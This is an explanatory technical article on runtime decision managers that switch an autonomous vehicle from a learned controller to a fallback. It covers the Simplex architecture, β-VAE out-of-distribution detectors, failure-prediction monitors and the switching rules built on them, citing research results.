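# Runtime decision managers that choose controllers after out-of-distribution alarms in autonomous vehicles

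## What a decision manager does in a self-driving vehicle

A runtime decision manager is software that chooses which of several controllers operates an automated vehicle's steering, throttle and brakes while the vehicle is moving. It is particularly useful in vehicles driven by machine-learned software, which can fail on sensor input unlike its training data. A separate detector scores each input and raises an alarm when the input looks too unfamiliar. The decision manager then either leaves the learned software in control or switches to a substitute controller.

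### The control loop and the learned controller

A self-driving vehicle runs the same loop many times a second. Cameras, radar, lidar (ranging by laser) and a speedometer measure the surroundings and the vehicle's own motion. Software turns these measurements into a steering angle and a speed. Motors carry out the command, and the vehicle's new position affects the next measurements. Errors can therefore compound. If a car steers slightly too far left, its next steering angle is based on a slightly different view of the road.

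*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) compares two broad ways to build the software that turns sensor data into driving commands. A staged pipeline splits the work into sensing, state estimation, localisation, motion planning and motor control. Developers can test and debug each stage, but the pipeline requires a large body of code. An end-to-end system replaces most of that code with one neural network, which maps sensor data directly to a steering or speed command. The network learns the relationship between image and command from recorded examples, so nobody has to write a rule for following a lane. NVIDIA's DAVE-II network works this way.

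A learned controller gets its behaviour from training data rather than from equations or rules that an engineer wrote. A staged pipeline can also contain learned parts, such as a network that finds other cars in the image. Ramakrishna and colleagues give three reasons why a learned controller is hard to vouch for. Its inner workings are opaque, so testers cannot tell how much of its behaviour they have covered. Mathematical verification tools do not work well on networks of realistic size. The network performs well only when its input resembles the training data, and even a slight shift can make its output inconsistent.

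Input that does not resemble the training data is out-of-distribution, or OOD. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, define this for camera images. The training set $\mathcal{T}$ consists of scenes, each a short run of similar images with features such as rain, brightness and type of road. An image $I_t$ at time $t$ is OOD if it does not belong to the distribution $P(\mathcal{T})$ from which those scenes came. If the training scenes contained no heavy rain, an image of heavy rain is OOD, and rain is the feature responsible. Careful data collection does not fully solve this problem, because developers can only test a vehicle against a model of the world or a finite set of recordings, and a vehicle that meets its requirements there may still fail to meet them on the road.

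The performant controller drives well in normal conditions but is hard to verify. In this field, it is usually a learned controller. A fallback is anything that can replace it, from a slower driving system to an emergency stop. A safety controller is a fallback that gives up speed or progress to keep the vehicle safe. The forward switch moves control from the performant controller to a fallback, and the reverse switch moves it back.

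### The Simplex architecture

Pairing an advanced controller with a simple one predates learned driving and began as a solution to a problem in factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had developed a better process. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought the whole process down. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and take a majority vote, but this didn't help because identical copies share the same design errors. Worse, an upgrade on a minority of the computers has no effect, however good it is, while a faulty upgrade on the majority makes the system fail.

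The alternative from Sha and colleagues, the Simplex architecture, drops the requirement that redundant controllers agree. Two controllers may issue quite different commands as long as both keep the plant within stated requirements. The architecture sorts the plant's states into operational states, in which the application runs correctly; mishap states, in which damage or injury occurs; and hazardous states in between. A trusted safety unit sits between the new software and the outside world so that it can keep the software's operation safe. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues had a computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran, including with bugs. They reported that the audience could improve the control but could not make it worse.

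*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh, Sha and colleagues, 1998) addresses the control-engineering side of the method and applies it to a vapour deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. The purpose was still to upgrade a running system. The design needed little change when it was later used with learned controllers, because neural networks, like new factory software, may perform better than what came before, but nobody can prove that they are safe.

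In its usual form the architecture has three parts: a performant controller, a safety controller, and a decision manager that holds the switching rule. (Authors vary the names. "Advanced", "complex" and "high-performance" all denote the performant controller, while "baseline" and "high-assurance" denote the safety controller.) Ramakrishna and colleagues write the command that reaches the vehicle in their 2019 paper as a weighted sum,

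$$C = W_1 \cdot C_{\text{performant}} + W_2 \cdot C_{\text{safety}}, \qquad W_1 + W_2 = 1.$$

In classical Simplex, the performant controller has a weight of 1 and the safety controller a weight of 0 most of the time. The weights swap when the performant controller is about to endanger the system.

With this arrangement, engineers need to verify only the safety controller and the decision manager, and the performant controller can stay a black box. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Lui Sha illustrates why with a sorting example. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. She can use the fast one and still always get a sorted list if she prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, checks that its output is in order (which takes little time), and runs the slow program if the check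 fails or a timer runs out.

Vehicles and aircraft allow no such check on the output, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the command's consequence. The decision manager rejects any command that might take the system into a state from which it could become unstable, and lets other commands through. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller that was new with the aircraft, and a secondary controller based on control laws used for more than 25 years on the Boeing 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable, so the secondary controller limits the normal one even when it is not flying the aircraft.

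To obtain this saving in verification, Sha requires proof that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the safety controller or the switching software, that the safety controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault under consideration. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) treats the design of the switching rule as the key challenge in any Simplex system. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) gives a recent version of the classical rule. The decision manager predicts the state $x'$ that the vehicle would reach after one control step under the performant controller's command. If $x'$ lies outside a region $\mathcal{X}$ that satisfies both the stability and the safety constraints, the safety controller takes over.

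### A complete example: the CARLA vehicle of 2021

The 2021 system of Ramakrishna and colleagues is a useful example because it is about as simple as an OOD-triggered decision manager can be. The vehicle runs only in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It has a forward-looking camera and a speedometer, and a DAVE-II network steers it from the camera images.

A failure of the network on its own supplies the motive. The researchers trained DAVE-II on images from two scenes and had it steer along a straight stretch of road. In conditions like those of the training scenes, its steering was accurate. They then set the simulator's rain to 60%, heavier than anything in the training images. The steering commands strayed from their normal values and the car crashed into a side wall. Rain was not the only trigger. In another run the brightness jumped from 20% to 50% after ten seconds, and the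 steering, accurate until then, went wrong from that moment on. (The percentages are settings in the simulator and not physical measurements.)

For the full system, the researchers generated eight training scenes of 750 images each, with rain and brightness between 0 and 50%.

1. Every thirteenth of a second the camera delivers an image.
2. DAVE-II computes a steering value from that image. CARLA's built-in autopilot, which is not a learned component and draws on the simulator's own data, computes another.
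3. In parallel, a detector compares recent images with the training data and reports whether the current one is OOD.
4. The decision manager receives the detector's result and both steering values. If the image is OOD, it passes on the autopilot's value; if not, DAVE-II's.

Step 4 is the whole switching rule. DAVE-II is the performant controller and the autopilot is the safety controller. For the forward switch, the decision manager simply uses the autopilot's number instead of DAVE-II's. In one test, the rain rose from 40%, inside the training range, to 60% two seconds into a 20-second scene. The recorded steering shows a spike where DAVE-II's output went wrong and the decision manager transferred control to the autopilot.

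In this modest test, the vehicle moved at a constant 0.5 metres per second, well below walking pace, and covered about ten metres per scene. The decision manager controlled only the steering, so it could not slow down or stop the vehicle. The researchers were mainly interested in the detector. They report detailed measurements of it but give no crash counts with or without the decision manager. The experiment shows that an OOD alarm can trigger a change of controller in a running loop, but not how many accidents that would prevent.

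### Switching on the input instead of the state

Ramakrishna and colleagues call their component a simplex decision manager. It is wired like Simplex but uses a different switching rule. A classical decision manager switches based on the vehicle's state, such as its position, speed, or distance from a boundary, while the one in the CARLA vehicle switches based on how familiar an image is. In Sha's examples, the sorting system checks the untrusted program's output, and classical Simplex checks the state to which a command would lead. An OOD detector checks only the controller's input.

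If heavy rain sets in while a car is in the middle of its lane, the car's state is still safe, so a classical rule leaves the learned controller in charge until the car is about to leave the safe region. An OOD alarm can come earlier, before bad steering has moved the car. If a car instead drifts towards the kerb on a dry, clear day because the network has made a mistake, the images are ordinary and the OOD detector raises no alarm, but the classical rule would catch the drift.

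An OOD alarm also changes the safety guarantee. In classical Simplex, the boundary encloses states that the safety controller can handle, so the forward switch always happens while that controller can still keep the vehicle safe. An OOD alarm doesn't indicate whether a fallback would work, and it may come when the car has ample room or when no fallback could save it. The decision manager is also harder to verify as a whole. A one-line switching rule is easy to check, but it is only as good as the alarm that triggers it. In the 2021 vehicle, that alarm comes from another neural network, with thresholds that the researchers tuned by trial, so safety still depends partly on a neural network.

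The state-based rule is not necessarily the better choice for a learned driver. Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that the controllers can observe the state of the plant, which is reasonable for a pendulum on a laboratory bench. But when a car estimates its lane position from the camera, conditions that upset the steering network, such as rain, can also corrupt that estimate. The input check and the state check fail in different situations, so there is good reason to run both. Few designs seem to do so. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) name the shift between training data and the real world as a common cause of failure in neural networks, but the safety monitor they built for a pendulum and a small rover checks the state of the system, and they leave OOD detection to future work.

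### What the one-line rule leaves open

The CARLA rule treats every alarm the same way. In one test, the detector also raised the alarm on a road segment absent from the training data, although rain and brightness were both within their training ranges. Unfamiliar roadside buildings might ruin the steering or have no effect on it, so a better decision manager needs a way to determine whether the cause of an alarm affects the driving.

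A decision manager also needs more than one controller to switch to. The paper suggests one that runs on radar or lidar when rain has spoiled the camera image, and one with less autonomy when the unfamiliar feature is heavy traffic. Its detector reports which feature is the likely cause of the alarm, but the rule does not use that information, and the paper lists controller selection as future work.

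When the weights switch from one controller to the other in a single step, the command to the wheels jumps by the full difference between the two controllers' commands. This hardly matters at half a metre per second, but passengers in a faster car would feel a jerk.

The paper states no separate rule for switching back either. Taken literally, step 4 returns the steering to DAVE-II at the first image that the detector accepts, so on a road with intermittent rain the two controllers could alternate repeatedly. Nesti and colleagues warn that such alternation can itself make a vehicle unstable.

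A decision manager that always chose the safety controller would be trivially safe, as Ramakrishna and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper, but it would never use the performant, learned controller. A useful rule has to leave the learned controller in charge as often as it safely can. The CARLA experiment could not measure how much performance is lost in an unnecessary switch, because its autopilot drove at the same speed as the network it replaced.

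## What the alarm tells the decision manager

The detector in the 2021 CARLA vehicle has three outputs: whether the current image is OOD, which feature probably made it so, and whether the scene has recently changed. The switching rule used only the first. How far a better decision manager could rely on any of them depends on how the detector computes them, how late they arrive, and whether an unfamiliar image predicts bad driving.

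### From image to alarm

Ramakrishna and colleagues built the detector around a β-variational autoencoder (β-VAE), a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a short list of latent variables $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. Each latent variable is a small bell curve $q(z_l|x)$ with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta \, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big).$$

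The first term rewards a faithful copy of the image. The second penalises bell curves that differ from the standard normal distribution. It measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. When β is somewhat above 1, the latent variables partly separate, so that a few carry most of the information about features such as rain and brightness, and the rest carry little. An automated search selected β = 1.4 and 30 latent variables.

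The detector uses five of the 30 variables. The researchers chose them using two groups of training scenes, one in which the scenes differed mainly in rain and one in which they differed mainly in brightness. They measured how much each variable's KL divergence changed from one image to the next, and kept the variables for which this change varied most between scenes. The selection matters for speed as well as accuracy, because a detector with all 30 variables took about 400 milliseconds per image, far too slow for a camera that delivers 13 images a second.

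At runtime the encoder processes each new image $x_t$, and the detector averages the divergence over its $L = 5$ variables:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{KL}\big(q(z_l|x_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big), \qquad D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right).$$

A variable with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ contributes nothing, while one with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$ has a divergence of 2.

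A raw score like this has no natural scale. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new observation against known ones, supplies one. The researchers held back 2,000 of their 6,000 training images as a calibration set $C$ and computed a score for each. The p-value of a new image is the share of calibration images that score at least as high:

$$p_t = \frac{|\{\alpha \in C : \alpha \ge \alpha_t\}|}{|C|}.$$

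If 900 of the 2,000 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, $p_t = 0.45$ and the image is unremarkable. If only 10 do, $p_t = 0.005$, which is suspicious but weak evidence, because one ordinary image in 200 will have a p-value this low. At 13 images a second, a detector that raised an alarm at every such image would raise one about every 15 seconds on a normal drive.

The detector therefore looks for a run of low p-values. It combines the last 20 in a martingale, a quantity that works like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the images are unfamiliar:

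$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=t-19}^{t} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\,\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon.$$

Each p-value multiplies the winnings by $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the factor is $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, which is 0.75 for a p-value of 0.45 and 7.1 for a p-value of 0.005. A single low value soon disappears among ordinary ones, but 20 in a row produce an enormous product. The integral averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ so that nobody has to pick one. (An image that scores above the whole calibration set has $p=0$, for which the formula gives infinity, so a working version needs a small floor under $p$.)

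The last step is a cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control. It starts at $S_0 = 0$ and adds up the evidence in excess of an allowance $\omega$:

$$S_{t+1} = \max(0,\; S_t + \log M_t - \omega).$$

The detector raises the alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In the CARLA vehicle, $\omega = 14$ and $\tau = 100$.

### False alarms against delay

Choosing $\omega$ and $\tau$ means trading false alarms against delay. Ramakrishna and colleagues publish no curve of one against the other, but a rough one can be calculated from the formulas. Suppose every image has a p-value of 0.5 until heavy rain starts and 0.005 afterwards. With natural logarithms, $\log M_t$ stays below 14 for the first nine frames of rain, so $S_t$ remains at zero. $S_t$ begins to rise at the tenth frame and passes 100 at the seventeenth.

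Suppose instead that a car drives for an hour through rain at the upper end of the training range, and every image has a p-value of 0.05. None of these images is OOD. But once such values fill the 20-frame window, $\log M_t$ stays at 16.3, the sum grows by 2.3 per frame, and the detector eventually raises a false alarm.

| Threshold $\tau$ | True alarm after heavy rain starts | Distance covered at 50 km/h | False alarm in steady, familiar rain |
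|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 frames | 16.0 m | after 22 frames |
| 100 | 17 frames | 18.2 m | after 44 frames |
| 200 | 20 frames | 21.4 m | after 87 frames |

A higher $\tau$ only postpones this false alarm. A higher $\omega$ can prevent it. With $\omega = 18$ and $\tau = 100$, the sum stays at zero in the familiar rain, and the true alarm comes at frame 18 instead of 17. A developer who tunes only the threshold may therefore delay the true alarm without preventing the false one.

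Steady rain is a realistic worry. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that developers train a perception model on shuffled data from many trips, while a vehicle will probably meet only one kind of weather on any one trip. Its images resemble each other far more than they resemble a random sample of the training set. The martingale assumes that the images in the window could have come from the calibration set and that their order carries no information. Ramakrishna and colleagues keep the window short for this reason, but that does not help when all 20 images come from the same small part of the training data.

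### How late the alarm comes

The detector takes 74.09 milliseconds per image on one CPU core, and the camera delivers an image every 76.9 milliseconds, so the detector keeps up with less than three milliseconds to spare. The detection latency is much longer because evidence has to accumulate across frames. It averaged 12.6 frames over the four OOD test scenes, or 0.97 seconds at 13 frames per second.

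The test vehicle covered 0.48 metres in that time. At 50 km/h a car would cover about 13.5 metres, with the learned controller still steering on images unlike any it was trained on, and processing the last image could add as much as another metre. The figures for 50 km/h are extrapolations, since the researchers chose the 20-frame window for a constant 0.5 metres per second and say that it should depend on the vehicle's speed and the sampling rate. A faster car could use a shorter window, but each alarm would then rest on weaker evidence. It could also use a faster camera, but then the processing time of 74 milliseconds per image would be too slow.

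The delay was longer when the researchers tried the method on real photographs from a small part of nuImages, a dataset of street scenes recorded at two images a second. The detector missed the first five of 70 OOD images, a delay of 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 35 metres.

The headline accuracy figure for the CARLA tests is an F1 score of 96.98%. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of OOD images that the detector catches:

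$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The paper swaps the definitions of precision and recall. It divides true positives by the sum of true positives and false negatives and calls the result precision, and it gives the formula for precision as recall. F1 is unaffected because its formula is symmetric, but the separate figures are harder to interpret. For example, the paper reports a minimum sensitivity of 96%, the lower of its recall values for rain and brightness, which could be either recall or precision.

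F1 also does not measure the delay before an alarm. Each OOD test scene has 260 images, of which the last 234 are OOD. A detector that raised no false alarms and missed only the first 12.6 of those 234 would have an F1 of 97.2%, so a detector with a score in this range could still miss about the first second of every OOD event. F1 also does not show how often false alarms would occur on an ordinary drive, where nearly all images are in-distribution, and the only in-distribution test scene lasts 20 seconds.

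### Attribution and change

To attribute an alarm to a feature, the detector runs the same calculation on one latent variable at a time. Ramakrishna and colleagues call such a variable a reasoner. They chose the variables that responded most strongly to rain and to brightness as the rain and brightness reasoners, with stricter settings ($\omega = 18$, $\tau = 130$). Only the rain reasoner crossed its threshold when rain rose above its training range, only the brightness reasoner did when brightness rose, and both did when both rose. The reasoners took about 11.5 frames on average to respond, so a decision manager would have the likely cause at about the same time as the alarm and could choose a fallback to suit that cause.

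The unfamiliar road segment was a harder test. The detector's score rose above its threshold at once, but both reasoners' scores stayed below theirs. A decision manager could therefore infer that something other than rain or brightness was unfamiliar, but not that it was the new roadside buildings. The paper reports 46% precision for this exclusion of rain and brightness, against roughly 1% for the comparison detectors, which used one network per feature and attributed the new road to rain or brightness. Even 46% is too low for a manager to rely on when choosing a fallback.

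Attribution of this kind works only for features that the developers labelled and varied in the training data. The method groups all other causes, including conditions that nobody anticipated, as unknown. Correlated features are also a problem. On real roads, heavy rain usually comes with a dark sky, and if one latent variable responds to both rain and darkness, the method attributes the alarm to both.

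The change output indicates whether the scene differs from the one a moment ago. Ramakrishna and colleagues average the divergence over the last 20 images and feed the average into another cumulative sum ($\omega = 0.75$, $\tau = 1.2$). In a 50-second scene with high brightness between 9.5 and 29.5 seconds, this output detected both the start and the end of the bright period, each about 11 frames late. A decision manager could raise its risk estimate at the start, since abrupt changes make a collision more likely, and treat the end as a hint that the learned controller may soon be usable again.

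As published, though, the calculation compares the average with a fixed number rather than with earlier images. It would presumably also react to a drive that began and stayed in strong glare, and it might miss a sudden shift between two familiar conditions with similar scores. The published tests include neither case.

### Other kinds of detector

The β-VAE is one of many detector designs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) surveys detectors and groups them by whether they learn without labels, with labels, with some labels, or by reinforcement. The β-VAE network learns without labels, although its designers needed labelled rain and brightness values to choose the five variables.

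Detectors also differ in what they measure. Some compute the distance between a new input and the training data, or the input's likelihood under a learned model of those data. Others estimate the driving network's confidence, for example by checking whether several separately trained copies of it agree. Sinha and colleagues caution that an image classifier is often highly confident when it gives a wrong answer on an OOD input.

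Another common method also uses an autoencoder's decoder to rebuild the image, and treats a poor copy as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. This fails when the network copies unfamiliar input well, and *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) describes how anomalous data can go completely undetected as a result. In the CARLA tests, a reconstruction-based detector had an average latency of 13 frames and Deep-SVDD, which draws a boundary around the training data, took 11, so neither came close to removing the delay of about a second.

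### Unusual input and predicted failure

All these detectors except the confidence-based ones measure how unusual an input is, but a decision manager needs to predict whether the controller is about to drive badly. For the nuImages test, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained the detector on scenes with medium and high numbers of pedestrians and vehicles, and the OOD images lacked pedestrians or traffic. The detector correctly raised an alarm, but the alarm meant that the street was emptier than in the training scenes, which is little reason to take control away from the controller.

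The network can also misclassify an input without triggering an alarm. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions for which the developers designed the car, while a rare European sign lies inside them but may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the network to learn it. The network may also have failed to learn some other sign because of the training settings, even though the training data included images of it. An out-of-distribution detector that compares inputs with the training data is unlikely to raise an alarm at that last sign. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a 2024 study of how to set monitor thresholds, also notes that training sets often contain images that the trained network misclassifies.

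In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. They warn that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for aircraft that land using cameras. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate, wherever those inputs lie relative to the training data.

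Sinha and colleagues add that a wrong prediction need not cause a failure either. In their example, a delivery drone's camera network fails to detect objects it has never seen. Missing a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed probably does no harm, but missing a nearby tree may cause a crash. The consequences of the same perception error depend on the drone's position and speed and on what the planner does with the information. Sinha and colleagues therefore regard uncertainty about the input as an important first step, but not enough to monitor the whole system.

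Recent driving studies have measured the gap. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested several monitors on 4,439 frames processed by LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images. They counted a frame as a failure if the lanes the network drew were off by more than 0.5 metres on average. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random failed frame above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best novelty score, which like the β-VAE's measures how unusual the network's internal representation is, reached 0.729. A monitor trained on actual failures reached 0.780 using the internal representation and 0.825 using only the lanes the network had drawn.

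Novelty therefore does help predict failure, but the frames that the novelty monitor accepted still had an average error of 0.472 metres, only 5.6% lower than the average over all frames. This test probably understates the value of novelty somewhat, because the frames came from the dataset's own validation split and not from a staged change of weather. The output-only monitor performed well, which is useful for a decision manager because the manager already receives the controller's output. The result was similar for VAD, an end-to-end planner. The car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path predicted large planning errors with an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.868 for the planner's internal representation. Adding the internal representation to these inputs did not clearly improve the predictions.

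A monitor trained on failures can also warn before a failure happens, instead of raising an alarm after a condition has begun. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) recorded collisions, ignored red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route while three networks drove in CARLA. They then trained a small monitor to recognise the two seconds before each event from the networks' internal representations. On DriveTransformer, one of the three networks, the monitor's AUROC was 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a monitor that looks for sudden changes in recent plans and commands.

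With the threshold set so that at most 5% of harmless frames caused an alert, the monitor warned of about half of DriveTransformer's failures and more than 70% of the other two networks' failures. The average warning time for DriveTransformer was 0.70 seconds if missed failures count as zero, or 1.4 seconds for the failures it caught. The simulator runs at 20 frames a second, so a 5% rate means one false alert per second on average, although they probably come in clusters. This is a serious problem because a decision manager that gave up the learned controller at every alert would seldom use it. The false-alert rate also varies by route, ranging from 2.7% to 6.4% when Liang and colleagues applied fixed thresholds to new routes.

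*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a failure monitor to trigger braking. The monitor, RiskMonitor, predicts whether the planned path will lead to a collision. In a simulator of staged dangerous encounters, the car braked to a standstill whenever the predicted risk was high, and the collision rate of UniAD, another end-to-end planner, fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. At a setting that caught half of all collisions, 95% of the alarms in these encounters were correct. On recorded real driving, where collisions are much rarer, between 46.5% and 63.1% of alarms were correct, depending on the planner.

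On this evidence, a monitor that learns from failures is the better basis for a switching decision in conditions like those it was trained in. But the monitor is itself a learned component, so if no recorded failure involved heavy rain, nobody knows what it will do in heavy rain. An OOD alarm is informative in exactly that situation. A decision manager that receives both signals could act when the monitor predicts a failure, and use the OOD alarm to decide when to distrust a prediction that no failure will occur.

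## Deciding when to take control from the learned controller

An OOD alarm, a predicted failure and a check on the car's position can each be a reason to replace the learned controller. The decision manager needs a rule for when such reasons trigger a forward switch, and researchers have built at least five kinds of rule.

| Rule | Inputs | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
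| Any alarm | One alarm, on or off | None | Fallback while the alarm is on | Switches for harmless novelty |
| Reachable set | Vehicle state, current command, obstacle list | Project every possible position a short time ahead and look for an overlap with an obstacle | Fallback if there is an overlap | Ignores obstacles missing from the list |
| One-step score | Speed, road, weather, traffic, faults, alarms | Estimate speed and collision likelihood under each controller | The controller with the higher score | Poor estimates outside the simulated conditions |
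| Disagreement | Two controllers' commands | Compare their difference with a threshold | Alert to a human driver | Both controllers make the same mistake |
| Running risk | Faults, environment, monitor outputs | Multiply the rate of threats by the chance that the safeguards fail | An accident rate, to compare with a limit | Safeguards fail together |

### Switching on any alarm

The 2021 CARLA vehicle switched controllers whenever its detector raised an alarm. Larger designs often do the same with more monitors. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) describes vehicles with monitors for operational hazards, such as OOD input, and for system hazards, such as a broken sensor. When a monitor detects a hazard, the decision manager hands control to a safety controller, which may slow the car, brake or alert the driver.

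This rule needs no model of the car or list of obstacles, and it takes almost no computing time. But, like the CARLA vehicle, it treats every alarm alike, reacts about a second late and never checks whether the fallback would do better. If both controllers steer by the same camera, switching in heavy rain may not help.

### Looking for a collision in the reachable set

A car's reachable set contains every state it could reach within a given time. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Patrick Musau and colleagues use a decision manager that computes this set while the car is moving and takes control from the learned controller if the set touches an obstacle. It runs this check 20 times a second. They used the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, a stereo camera and a small onboard NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer.

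1. It takes the car's position, heading and speed, together with the command that the performant controller has just issued. It assumes that this command will stay the same for the next second.
2. From a simple model of the car's motion, it calculates where the car could be during that second and covers those positions with rectangles, at first one for each tenth of a second. If the model is right, the rectangles always enclose the true set, so they may be too large but never too small.
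3. It projects the other cars forward at their present speed and direction. Their reachable sets, the track walls and the fixed obstacles together make up the unsafe set $\Lambda$.
4. If $R_{[0,\,1\text{s}]} \cap \Lambda = \emptyset$, the two sets have no point in common and the command goes through. Otherwise the safety controller takes over.
5. If time remains, it halves the time step and repeats the calculation. Smaller rectangles fit more tightly, which can remove an overlap that existed only because the first ones were too big.

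The check is allowed 25 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control period. On the Jetson, it took about 10 milliseconds on average and missed at most 0.03% of its deadlines.

In simulation, Musau and colleagues tried the rule with three performant controllers: one that follows a path along the centre of the track, a DAVE-II-style network that steers from camera images, and one that heads for the widest gap. They varied the target speed from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second, put two or three cars on the track, and ran each combination five times for a minute, with and without obstacles. Converted from percentages to runs, the results are:

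| Performant controller | Runs with a collision, no switching | Runs with a collision, with switching |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The camera network is the most relevant case here, and the switching rule prevented most of its collisions. The gap follower had more collisions with switching than without it, although Musau and colleagues write that collisions decreased for this controller too. All ten of its collisions with switching happened at 0.5 metres per second with two cars on the track, where it had none on its own. The cause is unclear, but nobody had verified the safety controller, which was a slower version of the gap follower that stopped when an obstacle came within half a metre. A switching rule can add collisions if the fallback controller is unsafe.

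A longer time horizon eliminated the remaining collisions in later experiments, but the safety controller then drove much more of the time. The horizon matters because the check only tests whether the present command leads to a collision, not whether the safety controller could still prevent one. A car may already be in an inevitable collision state, in which every manoeuvre ends in a crash. One second was enough for the F1/10 because it can stop in about that time at speeds below 1.5 metres per second. A full-size car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 2.3 seconds and 16 metres to stop.

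In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) keep the classical Simplex rule, under which the manager takes control from the learned controller when a command would carry the car out of the states that the safety controller can handle. They call these states the recoverable region and prove, before the car drives, that the safety controller meets the safety requirement from each one.

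Such proofs rely on overestimates of where the car might go, so the region is smaller than it could be and some switches are unnecessary. After a switch, the manager checks the state that the rejected command would have led to. If it can prove that the safety controller could have kept the car safe from there, it adds that state to the region and doesn't intervene next time. If the proof fails, it searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that steers the car back into the region. The proofs hold only for the modelled car and surroundings, so a region computed for a dry road can't be relied on for a wet one.

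### Scoring both controllers

Luo and colleagues wanted a rule that could leave the learned controller in charge when an alarm mattered little. In their CARLA vehicle, the performant controller is a learned driver that uses three cameras, and the safety controller is the simulator's autopilot. The manager scores each controller $a$ in the current situation $s$:

$$R(s,a) = \alpha_1 \cdot \lambda_p(s,a) - \alpha_2 \cdot \lambda_f(s,a).$$

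Here $\lambda_p$ is the controller's expected average speed on a normalised scale, $\lambda_f$ is its likelihood of a collision, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are weights. The manager makes the forward switch if the safety controller has the higher score.

The situation $s$ includes the car's speed, the road's type and curvature, the weather, the traffic density, any failed sensors and the state of the OOD detector. An alarm is therefore only one input and doesn't force a switch. The manager recalculates the scores when the road, weather or traffic changes, a component fails, or a monitor's output changes.

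A neural network supplies $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_f$. To train it, Luo and colleagues ran 111,800 short simulations with each controller on 50 road segments. They varied the weather and traffic at random and blurred or blocked some of the cameras. At runtime the manager only has to query this network, which is fast enough for a forward switch.

The weights determine how much danger the rule accepts in return for speed. Write $P$ for the performant controller and $S$ for the safety controller. The manager switches when

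$$\lambda_f(s,P) - \lambda_f(s,S) > \frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2}\,\big[\lambda_p(s,P) - \lambda_p(s,S)\big].$$

Luo and colleagues tuned the weights by hand and set both to 1. Suppose the normalised speeds are 0.9 for the learned controller and 0.6 for the autopilot. The learned controller then stays in charge until its collision likelihood is 0.3 higher than the autopilot's, which would be a very high risk to accept on a real road. Lowering $\alpha_1$ to 0.01 would reduce this difference to 0.003. The example uses invented speeds, so it doesn't show how the CARLA vehicle behaved, but a developer who copied the weights without checking the scales could get a very dangerous rule.

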